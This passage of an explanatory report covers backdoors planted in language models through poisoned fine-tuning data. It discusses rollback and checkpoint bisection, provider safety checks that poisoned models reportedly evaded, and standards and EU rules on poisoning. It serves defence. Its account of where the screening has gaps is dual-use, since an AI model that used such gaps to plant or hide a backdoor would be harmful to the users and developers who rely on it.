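A developer can roll back quickly only if it has kept the previous model ready to run, along with that model's system message and software. The previous model may also contain the backdoor, so staff should test the suspected trigger on it before switching.

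If the developer has kept every intermediate version, it can find the batch that introduced the backdoor by testing the middle version, then the middle of the half in which the backdoor first appeared, and so on. With 64 versions, this takes six tests, as long as the backdoor persisted once it had formed. The developer should then return to the last version before that batch and repeat the later training without it. Continuing to train the poisoned model on clean data takes less compute, but backdoors have survived this in several experiments. The developer should also discard any training data the poisoned model wrote, since a model can pass on traits through text that looks unrelated to them.

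### What fine-tuning services check

Companies that fine-tune models for customers run their own safety checks before deployment. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 harm categories, such as hate, violence and illicit advice. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many responses fail.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Microsoft scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if the rate of harmful responses is too high. Customers can't change these thresholds.

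Neither description mentions looking for triggers or using the data to design tests of the model. Egler and colleagues trained all their malicious models through OpenAI's service and report that the models evaded existing defences. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. Even in the set with 10 bad examples, it flagged only harmless content.

OpenAI advises customers to also run their own evaluations on examples held out from the same dataset. This is sensible for measuring quality, but if contributors have poisoned the dataset, some of the held-out examples will contain the attacker's answers. Microsoft does not store training data for its safety evaluations, only the final verdict, so customers who may need to investigate later should keep their own unchanged copy of the data.

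OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and its remaining active customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft said it would continue to offer fine-tuning of GPT-4o after OpenAI stopped. The closure removes one way to plant a backdoor in a private copy of a model, but it doesn't affect the chats and ratings that providers use to train their own models.

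### Official rules and guidance

The best-known guidance on poisoning, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary. It covers defences such as cleaning training data and reconstructing triggers, and it recommends checking datasets downloaded from the web against published hashes. A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since it was published, so it can't reveal a chat that was poisoned from the start.

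OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, includes data and model poisoning in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It advises developers to track where data came from, vet suppliers, keep versions of datasets and test models with red teams. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes training data poisoning. Its countermeasures include cleaning the data and testing models for backdoor triggers, but developers have to work out which triggers to test.

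Article 15 of the EU AI Act will be binding only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It will require these systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attempts to manipulate their training data. A general chatbot is not normally classed as high-risk.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that was in force by late July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products that other EU laws already regulate. The delay is meant to allow time for technical standards, which matter for poisoning because Article 15 does not specify a test or a minimum detection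 rate.
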